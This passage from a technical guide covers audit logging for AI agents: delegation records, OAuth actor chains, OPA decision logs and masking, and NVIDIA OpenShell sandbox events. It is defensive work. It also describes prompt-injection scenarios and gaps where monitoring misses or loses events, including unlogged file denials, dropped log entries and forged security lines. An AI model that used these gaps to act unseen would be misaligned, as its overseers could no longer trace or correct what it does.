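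A smaller test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events and measured the overhead of the extra fields. They increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. At the busiest level in the simulation, two million delegations a day with 500 events each, the extra 247 bytes per event would add 247 gigabytes a day. Searches ran about as fast as before but were easier to write. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, typical questions took one to three steps instead of five to fourteen.

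### What to record from an identity check

The gateway's entries show which grant an action belonged to, but they have no fields for what the grant allowed or when it expired, which come from the identity system. An agent usually proves its right to call a service with an *access token*, a string that an authorization server issues. Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so anyone who can read a log containing such a token can use the agent's authority until the token expires.

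The log should instead contain the results of checking the token. For the refund, they might be:

| Identity result | Field in the token | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication outcome | none; the service that checks the token supplies it | accepted |
| Principal | `sub` | support-department |
| Acting agent | `act` | support-agent |
| Issuer, the server that created the token | `iss` | login.shop.example |
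| Audience, the service it is meant for | `aud` | payments.shop.example |
| Scopes, the permissions it carries | `scope` | refund:create |
| Expiry | `exp` | 14:15 |
| Token identifier | `jti` | t-4471 |

The token identifier lets an investigator find every call made with a stolen token. It should be opaque, meaning it reveals nothing about the principal and can't be used in place of the token. If the token fails verification, the log should mark its other values as unverified, since anyone can write "support-department" into a forged token.

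*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to log "the authorization token used" whenever one agent calls another, but its sample record contains only the scopes, which are safer to log.

The record should also include requested permissions, because they can differ from the granted ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a department's agent asked for another agent to receive a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. The department's agent had no payment right to pass on, so the check granted neither, and a log of only the granted permissions would have omitted the request.

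### How token exchange records who acts for whom

The `act` field comes from *RFC 8693*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that extends OAuth, the common framework for giving programs limited access to a service. The standard lets a program exchange one token for another. Before paying the refund, the shop's agent sends the authorization server a *subject token* for the department and an *actor token* for itself, and names the service it will call. The server checks both tokens, and can look in the department's token for a `may_act` field that names who may act for the department. It then issues a token with the department as `sub` and the agent as `act`, so the payment service can log both.

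If the agent sends only the subject token, the result is *impersonation*. The new token identifies only the department, so the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from the department. The authorization server may still be able to identify the program that requested the token, so its log is the place to look for the agent's identity.

When several agents are involved, the server can nest one `act` field inside another. Suppose the support agent passes the refund to a payment agent:

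```
"sub": "support-department",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. *RFC 8693* forbids services from considering earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. But the earlier actors may be an investigator's only sign in the payment service's log that the support agent was involved.

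Such a chain can be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nesting but does not define common rules for extending, preserving or checking the chain over successive exchanges. The standard also does not specify whether an agent that exchanges tokens twice should appear twice. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) likewise finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors.

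The new token can also remain valid after the old one ends. In a worked example by Jones and colleagues, the new token expires 59 minutes and 10 seconds after the subject token it was exchanged for. Cancelling the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one either. An investigator who finds a payment made after the department's token expired therefore cannot conclude that the payment service accepted an invalid token. The investigator can trace the payment back only if the authorization server logged both token identifiers at each exchange. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, is stricter and requires that withdrawing authority at any point in the chain also remove it from every agent further along. It also requires each trace entry to record the authority that remained when the tool ran.

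In a draft, Prasad and colleagues propose an identifier that stays the same through all exchanges in a workflow, and optional signatures by which each agent confirms its part. This identifier is narrower than Mishra and Sharad's. The department's standing grant to answer customers would keep one delegation identifier for months, while each refund would start a new workflow with its own identifier. The draft also lets the authorization server hide earlier agents from the services that receive a token. This protects business relationships and personal identities, but an investigator then needs the authorization server's records as well as the payment log.

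### What the record can establish without payload

Mishra and Sharad say their record needs no prompts, tool arguments or messages. This is correct for attribution if the gateway assigned the identifiers properly. An investigator doesn't need to read the contact details or the report to see that event 3 ran under grant B.

A record without message text can still reveal private information. One of Mishra and Sharad's sample events contains the address `crm://accounts?q=q4`, which includes the agent's search term. If the shop's agent looked up a customer by name, the log would contain that name. Mishra and Sharad allow for redacting the address, and the shop could store an internal resource number instead.

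The required fields also leave out the refund amount, so they cannot show whether the shop's 25-euro limit applied. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* treats policy compliance as out of scope. *Auditable Agents* (2026) examines when a missing field makes a compliance question impossible to decide.

Intent is even harder to establish. If a planted sentence in a complaint leads the agent to read the contact details, the gateway correctly files the action under the active grant, just as it would if the department had wanted it. A program can still use the record to flag a change in what the agent does. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent assigned to summarize quarterly sales that then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel. The program could flag the new kind of data and the first act of sharing, since no new approval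 came before them.

To find the cause, an investigator has to know where the agent's instructions came from. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the graph of delegated authority from a graph of information, which traces content from its source (a user's message, a retrieved document, a tool's output) to the places it can reach. The information graph could show that text from the complaint reached the model before the model requested the contact details. As with the refund, an investigator usually needs the payload to judge whether the model followed that text.

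*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, requires every delegation to include a signed description of its purpose. For grant B, that might be "write a report on broken lamps for the supplier", which would help an investigator notice that contact details were out of place. But when one agent delegates to another, the delegating agent writes and signs the description, so a planted instruction that has misled that agent can also shape the stated purpose.

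## Open Policy Agent: recording a decision and masking its input

A delegation identifier can show which grant a refund belonged to, but not why the shop's software held the refund for approval. That reason comes from a *policy engine*, a program that checks requested actions against written rules and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that leaves enforcement to the software that calls it, so the shop's software queries OPA and then enforces the decision. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, also uses OPA to decide on network requests.

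### From the request to the answer

Before paying the 40 euros, the shop's software sends OPA this *input*:

```
{
  "amount": 40,
  "limit": 25,
  "customer_email": "ana@example.com",
  "token": "eyJhbGciOi..."
}
```

The last field is the agent's access token. OPA evaluates the input against rules in its own language, Rego:

```
package shop.refund

default answer := "deny"

answer := "allow" if input.amount <= input.limit
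answer := "approval_required" if input.amount > input.limit
```

The `default` line covers requests that match neither of the other rules, such as one without an amount. Here 40 is more than 25, so OPA returns "approval_required", and the software has to hold the refund until Maria decides.

The software, not the model, must fill in the limit, because the model could set it to 100 and get "allow". The shop could instead write the limit into the policy. The input would then not contain the number 25, and an investigator would have to look it up in the version of the policy that applied that day.

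### What a log entry contains

With decision logging turned on, OPA creates an entry for each answer. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists its fields, of which these matter most to an investigator:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `decision_id` | A unique identifier, which OPA also returns to the software that asked |
| `path` | The rule that the software asked about |
| `bundles` | The policy packages OPA used, each with its revision |
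| `input` | The data the software sent |
| `result` | The answer |
| `timestamp` | The time of the decision |
| `trace_id`, `span_id` | The trace and span in which the decision took place |

OPA's decision log has no field for the principal. Its `requested_by` field gives only the network address of the software that sent the query. The shop can add the principal and the delegation identifier to the input, and OPA will log them with the rest of the input.

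Unlike OpenTelemetry, OPA logs the whole input by default, so the refund's log entry would contain a working token unless the operator had written a rule to remove it. The *decision masking* page from Styra, a company that makes tools for OPA, describes a ready-made rule that removes tokens and authorization headers from the log.

### Masking the token and the email address

Before OPA uploads an entry, it looks for a masking rule and gives that rule the whole entry. The rule returns the locations of the fields to erase. For the refund, two lines are enough:

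```
package system.log

mask contains "/input/token"
mask contains "/input/customer_email"
```

The stored entry, with shortened identifiers, then looks like this:

```
{
  "decision_id": "7c1e",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:05:12Z",
  "trace_id": "5b8e",
  "span_id": "09fa",
  "bundles": {"shop": {"revision": "refunds-31"}},
  "path": "shop/refund/answer",
  "input": {"amount": 40, "limit": 25},
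  "result": "approval_required",
  "erased": ["/input/token", "/input/customer_email"]
}
```

The `erased` list lets a reader distinguish a field that the shop removed from one that the software never sent. A masking rule can also replace a value, for example with "REDACTED", and OPA then lists the field under `masked`.

Sensitive values can still get through. OPA ignores a mask for a field that does not exist, so if a developer renames `customer_email` to `email`, the address will appear in the log without any error. A rule that names the fields to keep is safer:

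```
package system.log

keep := {"amount", "limit"}

mask contains sprintf("/input/%s", [field]) if {
    some field, _ in input.input
    not field in keep
}
```

Masks also apply only to the input, the result and a cache that OPA keeps for replay. An operator can configure OPA to log certain HTTP headers. If these include the authorization header, no mask can remove the token from that part of the entry, so a collector that receives the entry later would have to remove it. The `erased` list can also leak data when software uses personal data as a field name. For example, if the input grouped orders under each customer's email address, erasing one group would add `/input/orders/ana@example.com` to the list.

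### Dropping whole entries

OPA can also leave out entire entries. The agent looks up orders all day, and the shop might decide that permitted lookups are not worth storing:

```
package system.log

drop if {
    input.path == "shop/orders/may_read"
    input.result == true
}
```

This saves space, but the decision log would then contain only the refused lookups. If customer addresses later turned up for sale, investigators could not tell from the log which orders the agent had read.

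OPA can also discard entries without a drop rule. According to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*, OPA waits 5 to 10 minutes between uploads by default, and it discards entries that exceed a buffer or rate limit set by the operator. When a buffer is full, it discards the oldest entries first. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore cause OPA to discard the record of what the agent did just before the loop.

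The decision identifier helps detect such losses. If the shop's software writes the identifier into its own log, an investigator who finds 7c1e there but not in OPA's log knows that OPA made a decision whose entry is missing.

### Rerunning a decision

An investigator may want to check that the rules led to "approval_required". OPA's rules are deterministic, so the same input and policy should give the same answer. Rerunning the policy on the stored refund entry gives "approval_required" again because the rule used only the amount and the limit, and both are still there.

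If the shop had also treated the amount as private and erased it, the rerun would return "deny" without an error, because neither comparison would match and OPA would fall back on the default. Replacing the amount with "REDACTED" would be worse. Rego ranks any text above any number, so every refund, even one of 10 euros, would appear to need approval. Before trusting a rerun, an investigator should check the `erased` and `masked` lists for fields that the rule reads.

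Tokens cause the same problem when a rule checks them. Styra suggests removing the token from the entry and storing its decoded contents, such as the principal and the scopes, in a separate field. During a replay, Styra's management software sets a variable that makes the policy read this field instead. The replay can then test what the rule did with the scopes, but only on the assumption that the original token was genuine.

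The policy version matters as much as the input. CapFence's *replay engine model*, the documentation of a small project, gives the example of a 5,000 payment. The first version of a policy required approval for payments above 1,000, and the second refused those above 2,500. Replaying the payment under the second version changes the result from "approval required" to "deny", although the original decision was correct. Styra's replay function also uses the current policy, which is useful for testing a planned change. To check the old decision, the shop needs the old rules, but OPA's entry contains only their revision number, so the shop has to keep every bundle for as long as it keeps the entries that refer to it.

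Some rules use information from outside the input. A rule might query another service for the number of refunds the customer has already had, and that number may have changed by the time of the replay. OPA can store such responses in the entry, but this is off by default, and OPA removes them from entries that are too large to upload. The responses may also contain customer data. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, avoids the problem by starting OPA without the functions for making web requests or reading the server's environment. This restriction is mainly meant to keep the server's secrets away from the rules, but it also means that the data for a decision has to be supplied explicitly. It also rules out Styra's replay variable, because a policy reads that variable through one of the blocked functions.

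*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) adds retrieved documents, summaries and classifier outputs to the list of necessary inputs. If the shop used a model to rate how suspicious each complaint was and sent the rating to OPA, the log would need to include that rating, because running the model again might give a different one.

### How much input to keep

Storing the full input gives the best chance of an exact rerun, including under rules written later. But the log then holds every token and address in the input, and needs to be protected accordingly. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a version of OPA that can send entries to several destinations, each with its own mask, so the shop could keep full entries in its own store and send masked ones to an outside vendor. The shop could also delete the full entries early. Styra's management software, for example,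 keeps entries searchable for 3 days and archived for 14 days by default.

The shop could instead store only the fields the rule used, with a reason code. An OPA rule can carry labels, such as `reason: over_limit`, which OPA adds to the log entry when the rule applies. An investigator can then read why the refund needed approval without running anything. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) includes a similar sample record of an agent's attempt to overwrite a configuration file, with the policy's name and two reasons in plain words.

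However, the engine that makes the decision also produces the reason code, so the code cannot reveal a mistake in the rule. *Brain API* (2026) reports that its detailed decision records were enough to answer all six of an auditor's questions, while an ordinary log of admissions and refusals was enough for two. Its developers chose the questions, and two of these concern alternatives that an ordinary checker never receives. The developers also reproduced 10 out of 10 decisions from the records alone, by picking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy. This confirms that each choice followed from the recorded verdicts, but not that the verdicts were right.

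The shop can also send OPA less data to begin with. The refund rule needs neither the email address nor the token, so the software could check the token itself and send only the two amounts. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes this approach for a different engine, Cedar. Some fields go to the engine unchanged, some go in a reduced form, and the rest stay with the agent's software. In one example, an agent sends an email with two attachments to Jane.Doe@Customer.COM, and the subject line contains a patient number. The engine receives only the domain customer.com, the message size and the number of attachments, which is enough for a rule about emailing people outside the company.

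Before reducing anything, the software computes a hash of all the original values and adds it to the permanent record. An auditor who later obtains the original email can check it against the hash. Oswal acknowledges that the engine relies on the software to compute the hash correctly. Predictable values can also be guessed from the hash, as with a plain hash of a customer number.

Reducing a value reliably is difficult. Oswal's first method for file paths removed only identifiers that stood alone between slashes, so it left `patient-record-778812` intact. The corrected method drops the whole file name, so no rule can depend on the file type. The system runs only in a few private pilots, and it is unclear how often companies would need the rules this design excludes.

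For the refund, sending OPA less data is the best choice, because the decision depends on two numbers that identify nobody. A rule about the customer could often use the result of a comparison instead of the email address. If the software got that comparison wrong, rerunning the decision would repeat the error, so the shop would still need to keep the original data for a while to check the result.

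### Recording enforcement as well as the decision

OPA's entry is evidence that the answer was "approval_required", but not that the software held the refund. A bug could make the software pay anyway, or skip the question to OPA altogether. The software therefore needs to write its own event when it holds, refuses or carries out an action, and include the decision identifier. An investigator can compare both with the payment service's log:

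| OPA's entry | Software's event | Payment log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Held, then approved | Paid | The software followed the rules |
| Approval required | None | Paid | The software ignored the answer, or its event was lost |
| None | None | Paid | The software never asked, or both records were lost |
| Allow | Attempted | Not paid | The payment failed |

*Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, requires a decision event and a final event for every attempted tool call. If a call is refused, its final event is "cancelled". A call without a final event therefore points to a crash or a lost record.

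Designers disagree about whether to keep decisions and outcomes in the same log. *Faramesh* (2026) keeps only decisions in its audit log, because a record of a payment cannot establish whether anyone authorized it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires one record that covers authorization, execution and outcome. With OPA, separate events are the natural choice, since OPA returns its answer before the payment succeeds or fails. A shared identifier is enough to join them later.

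The facts can also change between the decision and the payment. If Maria approves the refund in the evening and it is paid the next morning, a colleague may have refunded the order by hand in between. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking before execution whether the facts behind an approval have changed. In a set of constructed cases, its method detected all 15 outdated approvals. It needed 19 new evaluations when it compared only the facts relevant to each decision, and 23 when it compared everything. The developers wrote both the rules and the cases, so the result shows that the method works as designed, but not how often approvals become outdated in practice.

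With the present input, a second check the next morning would not help the shop, because the amount and the limit would be the same and OPA would give the same answer. The shop would have to add the total already refunded on order 8812 to the input and change the rule to count it. The new rule would also stop an agent from splitting 40 euros into two refunds of 20.

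## NVIDIA OpenShell: recording sandbox denials and the use of injected credentials

The shop's software checks with OPA before it pays a refund, but an agent that can run commands may also open files or contact other servers without any such check. A sandbox restricts these actions from outside the agent, whether or not the agent cooperates. NVIDIA's sandbox, OpenShell, also logs them and keeps the real keys to outside services away from the agent. Its log covers network connections in detail but records little about refused file access or which key a successful request used.

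### An isolated agent, a supervisor and a gateway

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes three main parts. The agent runs inside the sandbox, which has no direct route to the network. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox and decides which connections to allow. The gateway manages all the sandboxes, stores policies and credentials, and checks the identity of its users.

Suppose the refund agent runs `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to contact the payment service. The sandbox intercepts the connection, identifies the program and passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the program and the destination against the policy, adds any credential that the policy allows, opens the real connection and relays the traffic. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent.

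The sandbox gets the program's identity from the operating system, so the agent cannot claim to be a different program. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell also stores a hash of each authorized program file the first time the file is used. If the file changes later, OpenShell refuses the program's connections, so an agent cannot get around the policy by overwriting `curl` with its own program.

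The Linux kernel controls file access through a feature called Landlock, which lets the agent open only the paths on a list. The supervisor confirms that the sandbox's restrictions are in place before the agent starts, but it does not decide whether the agent can open each file.

### Event classes and severity levels

OpenShell writes its security events in OCSF, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format that lets a SIEM read events from many products. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* lists ten classes of event, each with a short prefix:

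| Prefix | OCSF class | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| `NET` | Network Activity | Connections, attempts to bypass the proxy, failed name lookups |
| `HTTP` | HTTP Activity | Web requests and decisions about them |
| `SSH` | SSH Activity | Remote logins to the sandbox |
| `PROC` | Process Activity | Programs that start, exit or run out of time |
| `FINDING` | Detection Finding | Security findings, such as an unsafe policy |
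| `CONFIG` | Device Config State Change | Policy reloads, file protections, changed settings |
| `LIFECYCLE` | Application Lifecycle | The start of the supervisor and its services |
| `AUTH` | Authentication | Successful and failed logins at the gateway |
| `API` | API Activity | Calls to the gateway and to models |
| `EVENT` | Base Event | Relay and proxy failures with no known destination |

A May 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* had only the first seven. The `AUTH` and `API` classes help establish authority because they can identify people. For example, the gateway records which user created a sandbox, and an investigator can use the sandbox's identifier to trace a connection back to that user. However, that user may not be the principal, and OpenShell has no documented field for a delegation. The shop could run each grant in its own sandbox and record which sandbox belonged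 to which grant.

None of the classes covers file activity. When the agent tries to open a forbidden file, the kernel returns an error, but NVIDIA documents no event for the attempt, or for system calls that the kernel blocks. If a planted sentence led the refund agent to search the disk for passwords, the log might list the program that did the searching but not the files the kernel refused to open.

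OpenShell assigns each event one of six severity levels. Allowed connections are "informational", failed name lookups are "low", denied connections are "medium" and attempts to bypass the proxy are "high". OpenShell uses "critical" when it kills a process that has run too long, and "fatal" for failures it cannot recover from. A SIEM rule that alerts only on "high" and above would report the killed process but not a blocked attempt to send customer addresses to an unknown server. If the agent sent the addresses to a permitted server, the entry would be "informational".

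### An allowed connection and a denied one

In the format that NVIDIA documents, the refund agent's log might contain these two lines (with the date left out):

```
14:07:03.212Z OCSF NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(71)
  -> payments.shop.example:443 [policy:refund_api engine:opa]

14:09:41.507Z OCSF NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl(86)
  -> upload.example.net:443 [policy:- engine:opa] [reason:no matching policy]
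```

| Field | Allowed line | Denied line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:07:03.212Z | 14:09:41.507Z | Time of the event in UTC |
| Format | `OCSF` | `OCSF` | A security event, not a debugging message |
| Class and activity | `NET:OPEN` | `NET:OPEN` | A program tried to open a connection |
| Severity | `INFO` | `MED` | Informational or medium |
| Action | `ALLOWED` | `DENIED` | The supervisor's decision |
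| Program | `/usr/bin/curl(71)` | `/usr/bin/curl(86)` | The program's path and process number |
| Destination | `payments.shop.example:443` | `upload.example.net:443` | The server and port |
| Policy | `refund_api` | `-` | The policy entry that applied, or a dash for none |
| Engine | `opa` | `opa` | The component that decided, here OPA |
| Reason | none | `no matching policy` | Why the supervisor refused |

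The allowed line shows that `curl` had permission to contact the payment service, but not what it sent. For a web request, the log can contain a second line with the method and URL, and that line's decision can differ from the first. For example, a read-only policy can let the agent connect to GitHub but refuse its request to create a repository. The log would then contain an allowed `NET` line and a denied `HTTP` line for the same attempt.

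By default, OpenShell's rules for web requests run in "audit" mode, in which the supervisor logs a violation but still forwards the request. A logged violation therefore does not always mean that OpenShell stopped the request. If the shop forgot to switch its payment rule to "enforce", a refund that violated the rule could still go through.

The full JSON version of an event has more fields. In NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, the record of a refused connection to github.com includes the sandbox's name and identifier, a unique event identifier and the command `curl https://github.com`. The reason in this record is `transparent_tcp_policy_denied`, although the cause was again that no policy allowed the destination, so a search for "no matching policy" would miss it. NVIDIA recommends counting denials by the action field, which is `Denied` in every record of a refusal.

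The supervisor also creates a request identifier for each web request it inspects. It writes the identifier into the request's security events and returns it to the agent's program in a response header. If the shop's software copied the identifier into the `execute_tool` span for the refund, an investigator could go directly from the trace to the security log. NVIDIA cautions that the identifier only links records and does not prove that anyone authorized the request or that the payment service carried it out.

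### Why the supervisor refused

OpenShell's denial reasons help an investigator to distinguish a missing permission from a fault or a possible attack:

| Reason in the log | What happened |
|---|---|
| `no matching policy` | No rule allows this program to reach this destination |
| `l7 deny` | The agent may connect to the server, but a rule refused this request |
| `resolves to always-blocked address` | The name led to an address that no policy can open |
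| `resolves to <ip> which is not in allowed_ips` | The name led to an address outside the permitted range |
| `port <n> is a blocked control-plane port` | The agent tried to reach a port that controls the server infrastructure |
| `request-target contains an encoded '/'` | The URL contained a disguised slash |
| `DNS resolution failed` | The supervisor could not find an address for the name |

The last of these may be only a typo. An attempt to reach 169.254.169.254 deserves more attention because cloud machines use that address for a metadata service, which can provide credentials. The supervisor checks the IP address as well as the name, since an attacker who controls a permitted name could point it at an internal server.

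Whether a connection is allowed depends on the program making it as well as the destination. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the coding agent Claude Code starts the program `node`, and the supervisor blocks `node` from connecting to a server because the policy for that server does not list `node`. Another program in the same sandbox might be allowed to connect to the same server.

The agent's program also receives an explanation. If the operator has turned on the policy advisor, the response to some refused requests includes instructions for proposing a narrow new rule, waiting for the policy to reload and trying again. A denial in the log can therefore lead to a new rule that allows the request.

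### Policy reloads and weakened file protections

Suppose the refund agent tries to reach a courier's server at 14:02 and the supervisor blocks the connection. An operator approves the destination at 14:04, and the agent connects at 14:05. Without a record of the approval, the log would contain a denied connection and then an allowed one to the same server, with nothing to explain the change.

OpenShell therefore logs each policy reload, with the old and new revision numbers and a hash of the new policy. For the courier's server, the lines might be (with shortened numbers):

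```
CONFIG:DETECTED [INFO] Settings poll: config change detected
  [old_revision:7306 new_revision:9182 policy_changed:true]
CONFIG:LOADED [INFO] Policy reloaded successfully
  [policy_hash:5d20]
```

The connection lines contain the name of the policy entry but not this hash, so an investigator has to look for the last reload before each connection. The shop also has to keep the old policies themselves, as with OPA's bundles. According to NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*, the gateway adds a line with the exact change when it approves a proposed rule.

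An automatic check, rather than a person, may have made that decision. The gateway uses formal verification, a mathematical check of everything a rule would permit, to look for risks such as access to a new server with credentials. Any such finding blocks automatic approval, which implies that some harmless-looking changes can be approved without a person. A useful record would identify the approver as a named operator or an automatic check.

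Weakened file protections need an entry for a similar reason. By default, OpenShell may start the agent even if it cannot apply the whole file policy, for example because it lacks permission to open one of the listed paths. NVIDIA warns that the agent may then be able to open files the policy should have restricted, though a separate set of mandatory restrictions still applies. An investigator who had only the policy file would wrongly assume all its restrictions were in force. If the operator chooses `hard_requirement`, startup fails when OpenShell cannot apply the whole policy.

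NVIDIA's pages differ on how serious such an event is. *Sandbox Logging* shows a medium-severity configuration event for a skipped path, while the security guidance describes a high-severity finding when OpenShell cannot fully apply the policy. An alert should trigger on either.

These file-protection events are also easy to miss, because the sandbox produces them and they go to its container's log, never reaching the supervisor's JSON file. The same is true of events for programs that start inside the sandbox. The agent's main process usually prints its output to the same log, so anyone who collects these events may also collect customer data that the agent printed. The agent could also print a line that imitates a security event, which makes this log weaker evidence than the supervisor's file.

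### From placeholder to real key

OpenShell's form of credential injection differs slightly from the one that Anthropic recommends, in which the agent sends its request without a key. In OpenShell the agent holds a placeholder, a meaningless string in the place where a program expects to find its key. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes the process, which for the refund would be:

1. An operator stores the payment key in the gateway and attaches it to the agent's sandbox.
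2. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell puts a placeholder in the agent's environment, the set of named values that programs read at startup.
3. The agent's program builds the refund request with the placeholder in the authorization header.
4. The supervisor decrypts the request and checks whether the network policy allows this program to reach the payment service.
5. The supervisor checks whether the key's *binding*, the list of places where OpenShell may send the key, includes the request's server, port and path.
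6. If both checks succeed, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

The second check is necessary because an agent may have permission to contact a server that should not receive the key. In NVIDIA's example, the policy allows connections to uploads.example.com, but a GitHub token is bound only to GitHub's servers. If the agent sends the token's placeholder to uploads.example.com, the supervisor refuses the request with status 403 and the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`. Without this check, a planted instruction could make the supervisor deliver the real token to any permitted server. A May 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Providers* described placeholder replacement but not this check.

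The supervisor also refuses a request if the placeholder is unknown, malformed or expired. It can replace placeholders in headers, URL paths and query parameters (the values after the question mark in a URL). If the operator turns the option on, it can also replace them in some request bodies and messages. It cannot replace placeholders on connections that the operator has told it to leave encrypted. It does not remove keys from responses.

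Injecting the key protects it from theft but not from misuse. A planted instruction can still make the agent send an improper refund request with a valid placeholder, and the supervisor will add the real key. To investigate such a refund, the shop would need a record of when the supervisor used the key.

### What OpenShell records about a key, and what it leaves out

OpenShell's documentation is more specific about refused keys than about successful ones:

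| What happened | What OpenShell records |
|---|---|
| The key did not belong at the destination | A denied event and a security finding |
| The supervisor requested a token for the agent during the request | A record of the kind `token_grant` |
| The supervisor replaced a placeholder with a stored key | An event for the web request, but no documented event for the key |

When the supervisor refuses a key because of its destination, the two events omit the secret, the placeholder, the name of the environment variable and the query string. This is sensible because the query string may contain the key.

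For a successful refund, the log shows an allowed request to the payment service. An investigator could infer that the supervisor probably added the payment key, but the program might have sent the request without one, or the sandbox might have had two keys for the same service. If the shop exports the supervisor's traces, the request's span can have a child span for the credential stage, which is better evidence that the supervisor handled a key. NVIDIA does not say that the child span identifies which key.

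This gap would matter if the payment provider reported that someone had stolen the key on Monday. The shop would want to separate its own agent's requests from the thief's, and an event for each use of the key would let it do so. OpenShell has no such event for stored keys, but for the refund it could look like this:

```
time                14:07:03
sandbox_id          3949f6fc
request_id          c41d
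credential_id       payments/refund-key
credential_version  12
destination         payments.shop.example:443
path_rule           /v1/refunds
scope               refund:create
expires             14:15:00
outcome             injected
response_status     201
```

The credential identifier serves the same purpose as the token identifier in an identity check. It needs a version because the gateway can renew a token under the same name, and an attacker might have stolen only one version. OpenShell already stores an identifier, a version number and expiry times for each service with stored credentials, which it calls a *provider*, so the developers could build most of this event from existing data.

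The destination shows where the key went. For the path, the event should record the rule that matched rather than the full URL, which may contain an order number or an email address.

The record still needs the key's scope, because OpenShell's binding limits where the key can go but doesn't fully limit what it can do there. A payment key might also permit transfers to suppliers. If a key has no machine-readable scopes, the shop would have to enter them by hand or write "unknown".

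The expiry time helps limit the damage from a theft. If the key expired at 14:15, the thief could not have used it for a payment at 15:00. A key that never expires should have an explicit expiry value such as "none", so nobody thinks the entry is missing.

The outcome has to separate the supervisor's action from the payment service's. "Injected" means only that the supervisor added the key. The response status, 201, shows that the service reported success, while a 401 would show that it had rejected the key. If the supervisor had refused, the outcome would be "refused" with the reason, and there would be no response from the service.

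### Keeping the collector's credentials from the agent

An agent that sends traces usually needs the address of a collector and a token for it. If the token were in the agent's environment, a compromised agent could use it from elsewhere to send false records, and a command that prints the environment could copy it into the trace.

According to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, OpenShell can export an agent's traces without giving the agent the collector's credentials. The gateway gives the credentials to the supervisor when it starts, and never puts them in the sandbox's environment. The agent sends its traces to a reserved address, 192.0.0.8, where the supervisor receives them. The supervisor labels each batch with the sandbox's identifier and forwards it to the collector with the real credentials. The agent never receives the collector's address or token, and it needs no network permission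 to reach the collector. An operator has to turn this relay on.

A compromised agent could still send a span through the relay for a refund it never issued. The supervisor marks the agent's traces with `openshell.telemetry.source=agent`, so an investigator can treat them as the agent's claims and compare them with the supervisor's own events. NVIDIA mentions no redaction at this point, so the shop would still need a collector rule to redact card numbers in the agent's spans.

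OpenShell also protects its log files better than before by keeping them in the supervisor's own file system, which commands in the sandbox cannot read. The May 2026 edition of *Sandbox Logging* described them as being inside the sandbox.

### Secrets in URLs and command lines

OpenShell leaves much of the payload out when it records events. The gateway's records of management calls omit the content of requests and responses, and its login events omit the credentials presented. Events for messages exchanged over a WebSocket, a lasting connection, omit the message text. But NVIDIA documents no general filter that removes secrets from every log line. It also warns in its security guidance that the sandbox does not scrub application output and that some frameworks include credentials in their error messages.

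Secrets can remain in URLs. The messaging service Telegram expects a bot's token in the URL path. In an example from the older edition of *Providers*, the agent requests `/bot<placeholder>/sendMessage`, and the proxy forwards `/bot123456:ABC-DEF/sendMessage`. OpenShell's web-request events contain URLs, but NVIDIA does not specify whether the event for such a request contains the placeholder or the token. It also promises to omit the query string only for refused keys.

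The shop can check both by sending one request with a dummy key in the path and another with it in the query string, then searching every log for the dummy value. This test would not find personal data, which no placeholder protects. For example, a request to `/customers/ana@example.com/refunds` reveals a customer's email address.

Command lines are harder to control because the agent can write anything in them, and the record of the refused GitHub connection contained the complete command. If the refund agent put its payment key in a `curl` command, the log would contain only the placeholder. But if the command included a password from a file or a card number from a customer's message, the log could contain the real value. The commands that coding agents save have the same problem.

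NVIDIA recognizes this risk for human operators. It recommends supplying the secrets that the gateway uses to renew tokens through an option that reads the value from the environment, because other users of the machine could see a command argument in the list of running processes. However, the same page shows how to type an ordinary key directly into a command. The safer form gives only the key's name and lets the program read the value.

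For the refund agent, a collector could delete the command line from each event and reduce the URL to a general pattern such as `/customers/{id}/refunds`. But the command may be the best clue to why a program tried to connect to an unfamiliar server, so the shop could keep the commands of denied connections in restricted storage for a few days.

The collector also has to handle OpenShell's short log lines, which contain the same URLs as the JSON events and stay on when an operator enables JSON. If the shop redacted only the JSON, the customer's address could still be in the gateway's log and on the supervisor's console.

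### How events get lost

Every permitted route out of the sandbox goes through the supervisor, so the supervisor can log each connection, but the event may be lost before it reaches permanent storage. NVIDIA calls the collection "best-effort" in its documentation and does not guarantee a complete audit history. This is narrower than what NVIDIA claims on a promotional page, that "No connection bypasses logging."

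Each copy of the log has its own limits:

| Copy | Limit | How events disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's memory | 2,000 recent lines per sandbox | Newer lines replace them, the gateway restarts, or someone deletes the sandbox |
| Supervisor's console | A queue of 1,024 lines | The supervisor drops new lines when the queue is full |
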